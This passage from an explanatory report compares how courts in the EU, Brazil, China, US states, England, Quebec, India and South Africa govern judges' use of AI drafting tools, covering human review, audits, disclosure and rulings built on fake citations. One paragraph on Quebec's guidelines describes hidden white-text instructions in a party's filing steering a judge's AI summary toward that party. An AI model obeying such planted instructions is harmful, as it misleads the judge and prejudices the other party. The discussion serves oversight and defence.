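The last row implies that about 24 of the 1,200 memos still contained a serious error when the judge relied on them. The court rechecked only 100 memos, so the true number could be below ten or above eighty. Readers could not estimate this range if the court had announced only that its tool was "92% accurate".

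The fourth row gives changes to wording their own count, which makes cosmetic editing less rewarding. Software can probably sort most changes into substantial and cosmetic, but the lawyer who rechecks the sample should review some of its choices.

Rechecking the sample would take one lawyer about 283 hours at 170 minutes per memo, the time assumed for the deposit memo. Searching for missing cases would add to that. Several courts using the same tool for the same task could split the work and pool their results, which would also narrow the ranges. A court that can't do any of this could still publish the first four rows, as long as it doesn't present them as a measure of accuracy.

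## How jurisdictions compare

Almost every set of rules requires a person to check the tool's output. The rules differ more on the other safeguards and on whether the parties learn that a court used AI. Most rows in the table cover courts' own use of these tools. A "no" means the instrument does not impose that duty, though a court may still adopt the safeguard voluntarily.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument and date | Force | Human review | Logging | External audit | Published rates | Disclosure to parties |
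|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act (2024), with court duties from December 2027 | Binding | Yes | Yes | No, vendors assess their own tools | Vendors declare accuracy | Yes, to individuals |
| Brazil | National Justice Council Resolution 615 (March 2025) | Binding | Yes | Yes | Audits of high-risk tools, not necessarily by outsiders | No | The judge decides |
| China | Supreme People's Court opinions (December 2022) | Policy for all courts | Yes | No specific duty | Tools must be open to review | No | No specific duty |
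| California | Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80 (September 2025) | The rule binds, the standard advises | Yes | No | No | No | Only for works made entirely by AI |
| New York | Interim AI Policy (October 2025) | Binding on judges and staff | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| US lawyers | American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) | Advisory | Yes, as much as the task needs | No | No | No | Sometimes, to the client |
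| England and Wales | Guidance for judicial office holders (October 2025) | Advisory | Yes | No | No | No | Generally no |
| Quebec | Joint guidelines (August 2026) | Advisory | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| India (Kerala) | High Court policy for district courts (July 2025) | Binding on district judges and staff | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| South Africa | No guidelines yet | | | | | | |

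### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most judicial drafting tools. Annex III, point 8, covers systems meant for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority, or for similar use in arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution.

The vendor's intended use therefore matters as much as the technology. If the landlord's lawyer and the judge in the deposit dispute use two products built on the same language model, only the judge's product is high-risk. Most ordinary law-firm tools fall outside the category, as does a general chatbot whose maker doesn't intend it for courts. However, under Article 25, a court that adapts such a chatbot to judicial work may take on the vendor's duties.

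Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk and does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting the filings by date.
- It improves finished human work, for example by correcting the grammar in the judge's order.
- It compares decisions with earlier ones to find departures, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
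- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The last exemption, for preparatory tasks, leaves the most room for argument. A vendor could call a research memo preparatory, even though Annex III expressly mentions legal research. The vendor makes the initial judgment, but must document its reasoning and show it to a regulator on request. None of the exemptions apply to a system that profiles people.

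Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article explicitly names), and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, a court using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum reviewing time, so a court could formally comply while giving its reviewers four minutes per file.

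Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the vendor must declare that level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Annex VIII puts those instructions in a public EU database, so outsiders should be able to read the figures too. No other instrument in the table comes as close to requiring published error rates. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy for court tools and doesn't define what counts as an error in a legal memo, so a vendor could count only invented cases as errors.

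Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets vendors carry out the required assessment themselves for most high-risk systems, including those for courts, so nobody outside the company has to test its accuracy figure before a court starts using the tool. Regulators can inspect the system and its documents later.

The Act does more than most instruments to inform the people affected. A court that uses a high-risk system to help make a decision about someone must tell that person, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Both provisions apply to individuals, so the tenant would benefit but a corporate landlord might not.

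Courts don't have to follow the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, because of the amending law of July 2026. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, and those systems could include tools that courts buy now.

### Brazil's register and risk classes

Brazil's National Justice Council, which oversees the administration of the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution binds every court except the Supreme Federal Court, over which the Council has no authority.

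The resolution bans some tools, including any that don't allow human review and any that predict crimes from personality traits. It classes others as high-risk, such as tools that weigh evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to the facts. Low-risk uses include transcription, removing names from documents and finding relevant precedents.

Drafting also counts as low-risk if the tool produces supporting text under the judge's instructions and supervision, and the judge completes the final version. The same software can therefore fall into different risk classes depending on how closely the judge reads its draft. If the judge signs without reading, the use is much closer to high-risk, but a regulator can't tell this by examining the product.

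Brazilian courts have to register their AI systems on Sinapses, a national platform where they can also share them. High-risk systems need an impact assessment, continuous monitoring and regular audits, and a national committee can change a system's risk class. But Brazilian courts build many of their own systems, and an audit by the court that built the system wouldn't be external.

Resolution 615 makes an unusual compromise on disclosure. Judges who use generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to say so in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The parties may not learn that the judge used AI, but the records make it possible to count how often judges use the tool and to find the affected rulings if it proves faulty.

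This works only for tools connected to the court's system. But if a court doesn't provide a suitable generative tool, the resolution lets judges and staff subscribe to one privately, subject to conditions.

It is harder to say how much of the resolution courts have carried out. They certainly have tools it covers. The Superior Court of Justice launched STJ Logos, a generative tool that helps its chambers analyse appeals, a month before the Council adopted the resolution. But an entry in the register shows only that a court has declared a tool and its risk class, not that anyone has completed an audit. The risk class is a judgment about possible harm rather than a measured error rate.

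### China's warnings to judges

The Supreme People's Court's opinions of December 2022 are policy guidance for courts throughout China. They rule out replacing judges with AI however far the technology develops. Judges may use AI results only for reference and remain responsible for their decisions. They can also refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

The same document promotes a safeguard in which software checks the judge's work, the reverse of human review. Its list of uses for AI in court management includes warnings about rulings that depart from similar cases. Such a system extracts the main features of a case, finds earlier judgments with similar features and compares their outcomes with the judge's draft. If the difference is large enough, it raises an alert.

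A warning like this could catch some of the errors a drafting tool introduces. If the tool invents a rule that landlords always lose, a ruling based on it will differ from hundreds of earlier ones. But the system would also flag a correct ruling that applies the new 21-day deadline, because earlier courts applied the old 30-day one. It would miss a mistake that all the earlier courts made.

The opinions put these warnings in the same passage as measures against corruption, which suggests that the warnings serve supervisors as well as judges. A judge who expects her court's leaders to ask about every departure from earlier cases may find it easier to follow those cases, even when the tenant in front of her has a better argument.

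Brazil classes as low-risk those tools that detect departures from earlier decisions. The EU's exemption is narrower because it applies only after a person has completed their assessment. A system that warns a judge before she signs probably wouldn't qualify, because it influences a decision she is still making.

The 2022 opinions call for tools that can be examined, tested and evaluated, and for clear explanations of what the tools can and can't do. They contain no detailed rules about query logs, but separate guidance from 2020 requires judges to search for similar cases in certain matters and to keep a record of the search in the case file, including the platform, method and results. That record would help an investigator trace a missing precedent.

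### California, New York and the American Bar Association

California's Rule 10.430 required every court that allows generative AI to adopt its own policy by December 2025. Each policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify AI-generated material and correct any errors. It must also bar them from entering confidential information into public AI systems.

However, the rule covers judges only for work outside their role in deciding cases, such as writing a speech or a staff memo. A judge who uses AI to help decide a case comes under Standard 10.80, which is advisory. The binding rule covers court staff whatever they use AI for. A research attorney who drafts a ruling with AI must therefore verify it, but the judge who adopts the draft is only advised to do so.

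The disclosure rule is also narrow. A court must disclose its use of AI only if the final version of something it gives to the public consists entirely of AI output. The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside, the two courts testing Learned Hand's tool, require no more than this. If the judge in the deposit dispute adds one sentence of her own to a five-page AI draft, the court doesn't have to tell the parties that AI wrote the rest. Both courts expect judges to edit AI drafts as part of human review, which is partly why the disclosure rule almost never applies. Under Standard 10.80, judges are only asked to consider whether to disclose.

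New York's Interim AI Policy applies to judges and staff, including in their work on cases, so judges must review what an AI tool produces. But the policy doesn't require anyone to tell the parties that AI was used.

New York has a separate model rule, in Part 161 of the court rules, for papers that lawyers and litigants file. Under this rule, the person who files a paper is responsible for any invented material in it, whether that person or the software introduced it.

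The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 interprets model ethics rules for lawyers, but it is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. The amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task, and it discusses disclosure to clients more than disclosure to opponents. Under the opinion, lawyers should tell clients about their use of AI if the client asks or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. They need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. Lawyers who charge by the hour can bill only for the time they spend, so they can charge for an hour spent checking the tool's memo but not for the four hours it saved.

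### English guidance and its South African readers

The judiciary of England and Wales issued its current AI guidance in October 2025 for judges, tribunal members and the people who assist them. In it, the judiciary describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administrative work, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that produces information the judge can't verify independently.

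Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. They generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, including any use of AI. The guidance suggests that judges may need to ask lawyers to confirm that they have checked any AI-assisted research. A judge can therefore question a lawyer about AI, but the lawyer has no equivalent way to question the judge.

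South Africa doesn't have its own AI guidelines for judges yet, so the High Court's Johannesburg division points its acting judges to the English and UNESCO guidelines, as Judge Opperman explains in *FJL v TGO* (2026). Acting judges are usually practising lawyers who sit temporarily. The division's induction programme warns them not to rely on AI for citations or summaries of cases. At a 2026 conference, the country's judiciary resolved to finalise a draft policy that would separate administrative uses of AI from those that affect decisions.

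### Quebec after the false citations

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited case law that didn't exist. National's *Where's the source for this?* says the Superior Court issued the judgment, for more than $120 million, in a commercial fraud case. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

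Quebec's courts were already working on rules, and the episode made the work more urgent, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). The province's four chief judges signed the resulting guidelines, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on 31 August. The guidelines are strict in tone and repeatedly state that only humans can judge. But the courts describe them as recommendations, both in the document and in the press release, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026).

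Under the guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, reason about the law or write any part of their reasons. They may consider using it to translate, to prepare a chronology of events they have already identified, to write a purely descriptive summary of testimony, or to find information in a particular document. They must then check everything it produces against the original source, such as the recording or transcript.

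Describing testimony is hard to separate from judging it. The guidelines allow a summary that reports what a witness said, in order, but not one that selects what is relevant. Yet any summary shorter than the testimony has to leave something out. If the tool omits the tenant's remark that the landlord promised to wait for her new address, it has selected what is relevant, even if no one asked it to.

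Under the confidentiality rules, judges also should not enter draft judgments, notes on a current case or any confidential or identifiable information into an AI tool. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material from a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories. Until the courts have their own secure tool, a judge who follows the guidelines closely can hardly use AI on a live case.

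Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports a lawyer's complaint that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how to use the technology properly. That is a little harsh, because the guidelines' checklist gives practical advice. For example, it has judges check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. Forming a view first would help them avoid anchoring on the tool's answer, and the record would let them see later whether the tool had changed their minds. But judges can ignore the checklist entirely, and the record covers their own thinking rather than the tool's output.

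Unlike most of the other instruments, the guidelines also address the risk that a party's document contains hidden instructions to AI tools, perhaps in white text on a white page. If a judge uploads the landlord's motion and it contains such instructions, the tool could produce a summary that favours the landlord. A reviewer who compares the summary with the visible text would catch an invented fact but might miss a subtle change of emphasis.

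Quebec judges started using these tools before the courts wrote any guidelines. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) says that several were using them personally, without institutional oversight, by 2024. The court ran a pilot from December 2025 to March 2026. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* required judges and the lawyers supporting them to verify all generated content rigorously. Five months after the pilot ended, the joint guidelines still said the province's judges had no authorised, secure tool.

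### India's stricter rule

India is still preparing national regulations on AI in court, and Kerala's policy covers only that state's district courts. In a November 2025 white paper, the Supreme Court's research centre called for independent checks of summaries and lists of precedents produced with AI, according to Law and Other Things' *Phantom Precedents*.

The Supreme Court of India has since attached consequences to a failure to check. In March 2026 it said a trial court's reliance on fake judgments might be misconduct and not just a legal error, as LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports. It went further in July, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026).

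A company tribunal in Mumbai relied on six precedents when it opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. The Supreme Court found that the citations for three of them didn't exist, and that the passages attributed to the other three weren't in the real judgments. One of the real judgments was also cited under the wrong case name. The bank that brought the proceedings said in an affidavit that its lawyers hadn't supplied the cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

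The Supreme Court held that a ruling relying on hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material did not directly affect the result. It cancelled the tribunal's order and the appeal ruling that had upheld it, and sent the case back to the tribunal without deciding who should win.

### Appeal as a backstop

The South African court faced a similar problem four weeks later and left the order under appeal in place. In *FJL v TGO*, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that they stay. In March 2026 the judge refused the father permission to appeal and made the order enforceable while the father sought permission from a higher court. The father challenged the enforcement ruling before three judges of the High Court in Johannesburg, who dismissed his appeal on 31 July 2026.

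Shortly before the hearing, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of mistakes in the acting judge's citations. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate, and a court researcher and a law librarian confirmed it. Only one of the twelve entries in the judgment's table is a wholly invented case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, but the acting judge had cited it in five paragraphs. Most of the others are real cases with a wrong reference or quotation. In some places the acting judge credited the mother's lawyer with references that she had never given him.

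Two of the three judges, Wright and Mahosi, held that the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Both sides had accepted that the errors didn't make the ruling void. Judge Opperman agreed with the outcome but wrote separately. She decided the question again using real law, and said she would send her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers for it to investigate the acting judge. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Her discussion of AI is not part of the majority's decision.

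The Indian rule gives a losing party a strong reason to look up every citation, because one fake precedent can overturn the whole ruling. The appeal court also doesn't have to guess how much the precedent mattered. But the rule penalizes the winning party for a mistake that may have been entirely the tribunal's. The bank has to argue its case again almost two years after the original order. In Johannesburg, a similar rule could have reopened, halfway through the year, the question of where two children went to school.

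The South African approach protects the party that won, provided the appeal court decides the question afresh. If the court only checks whether the result looks right, a judge who lets a machine write her reasons can avoid any consequence by reaching a sensible outcome.

A Quebec court has taken a middle position, though in an arbitration case. Ziegler and Cyr (2026) report in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* that the court cancelled an arbitrator's award because the invented cases were central to his reasoning and he had effectively delegated writing his reasons. A court that follows this approach can ignore a stray false citation, but it has to work out which citations the decision depended on. That can be difficult when the stated reasons may not be the arbitrator's own.

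Appeals also reach only a small share of errors. Suppose a court issues 100 orders with a serious AI error. If the losing parties appeal ten of them and their lawyers notice the error in half of those, the appeal court could correct at most five. In the Los Angeles debt cases, where only 6% of defendants respond to the claim, the share would be far smaller.

An appeal court can miss the error too. India's company appeal tribunal repeated all six citations in its own ruling, and the false precedents stood for 22 months after the original order.

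### What the parties need to know

Nobody told the father in *FJL* that AI might have played a part in the ruling. His lawyers found the mistakes by looking up the citations, which they could do without knowing how the judge wrote it. Checking citations won't show who made the decision, whether a tool left a tenant's best argument out of a summary, or whether its draft persuaded a judge who would otherwise have ruled for her.

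That last question may determine the outcome of an appeal. Opperman wrote that she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case if she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker. She couldn't conclude that from the citations alone. She thought it would be improper to discuss the errors privately with the acting judge, and he had no duty to disclose how he had written the ruling.

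She also looked for cases from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had delegated legal reasoning to AI, and found none. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because judges in those countries seldom have to disclose their use of AI.

Opponents of disclosure point out that judges don't reveal which paragraphs a clerk wrote. A notice might also encourage every losing party to appeal, or make judges avoid a useful tool for fear of looking lazy. If a court put the same sentence about AI at the end of every ruling, nobody would learn anything from it.

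These objections are strongest against a bare statement that the court used AI. A notice that identifies the tool and its task is more useful. If the tenant's lawyer knows that software summarised the witness testimony, she can compare the summary with the transcript and spend less time on the citations. In California, judges often release a tentative ruling before the hearing, so a notice at that stage would let the parties correct an error without an appeal. The comparison with clerks is as imperfect here as it is for anchoring.

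The last step of Quebec's checklist is for judges to consider whether "hypothetical disclosure" of their AI use would harm public confidence. The test is sensible, but a judge who concludes that disclosure would do no harm has little reason to keep the use private.

Even with a good notice, a tenant without a lawyer may not know what to check, and may not be able to afford an appeal if she finds an error.

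### Where rules and practice part

Human review is nearly universal and appears in every instrument in the table. Guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also guarantee access to a human judge and make AI output non-binding. Part of the appeal of human review is that it is easy to put in a rule. None of these instruments sets a minimum time for a review, requires courts to measure how many errors reviewers catch, or requires anyone to recheck a sample of approved drafts. A judge can therefore skim the first page of a draft and still report having reviewed it.

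None of these jurisdictions requires outsiders to test a tool before a court uses it. Brazil requires audits only for its high-risk class, which excludes most supervised drafting. No court has to publish its edit or override rates.

Courts have also written more rules for lawyers and litigants than for their own staff. In Canadian Lawyer's survey *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, 21 courts had guidelines for lawyers and litigants, but only three said they had rules on how law clerks may use generative AI. Clerks' research and drafts go to judges without an opposing lawyer seeing them first. Opperman makes a related point that opponents don't scrutinize judges' citations as they do lawyers' citations.

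Practice sometimes goes beyond what the rules require. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, asks lawyers for full copies of the decisions they cite, because a person who has invented a case will struggle to produce the whole judgment. New York has prompt logs that its AI policy doesn't mention. The Superior Court of Québec published a full report on its pilot, the *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), although the joint guidelines don't require one. The pilot's 22 participants, about 11% of the court's judges, were volunteers, and volunteers may well check a new tool more carefully than colleagues who receive it later.
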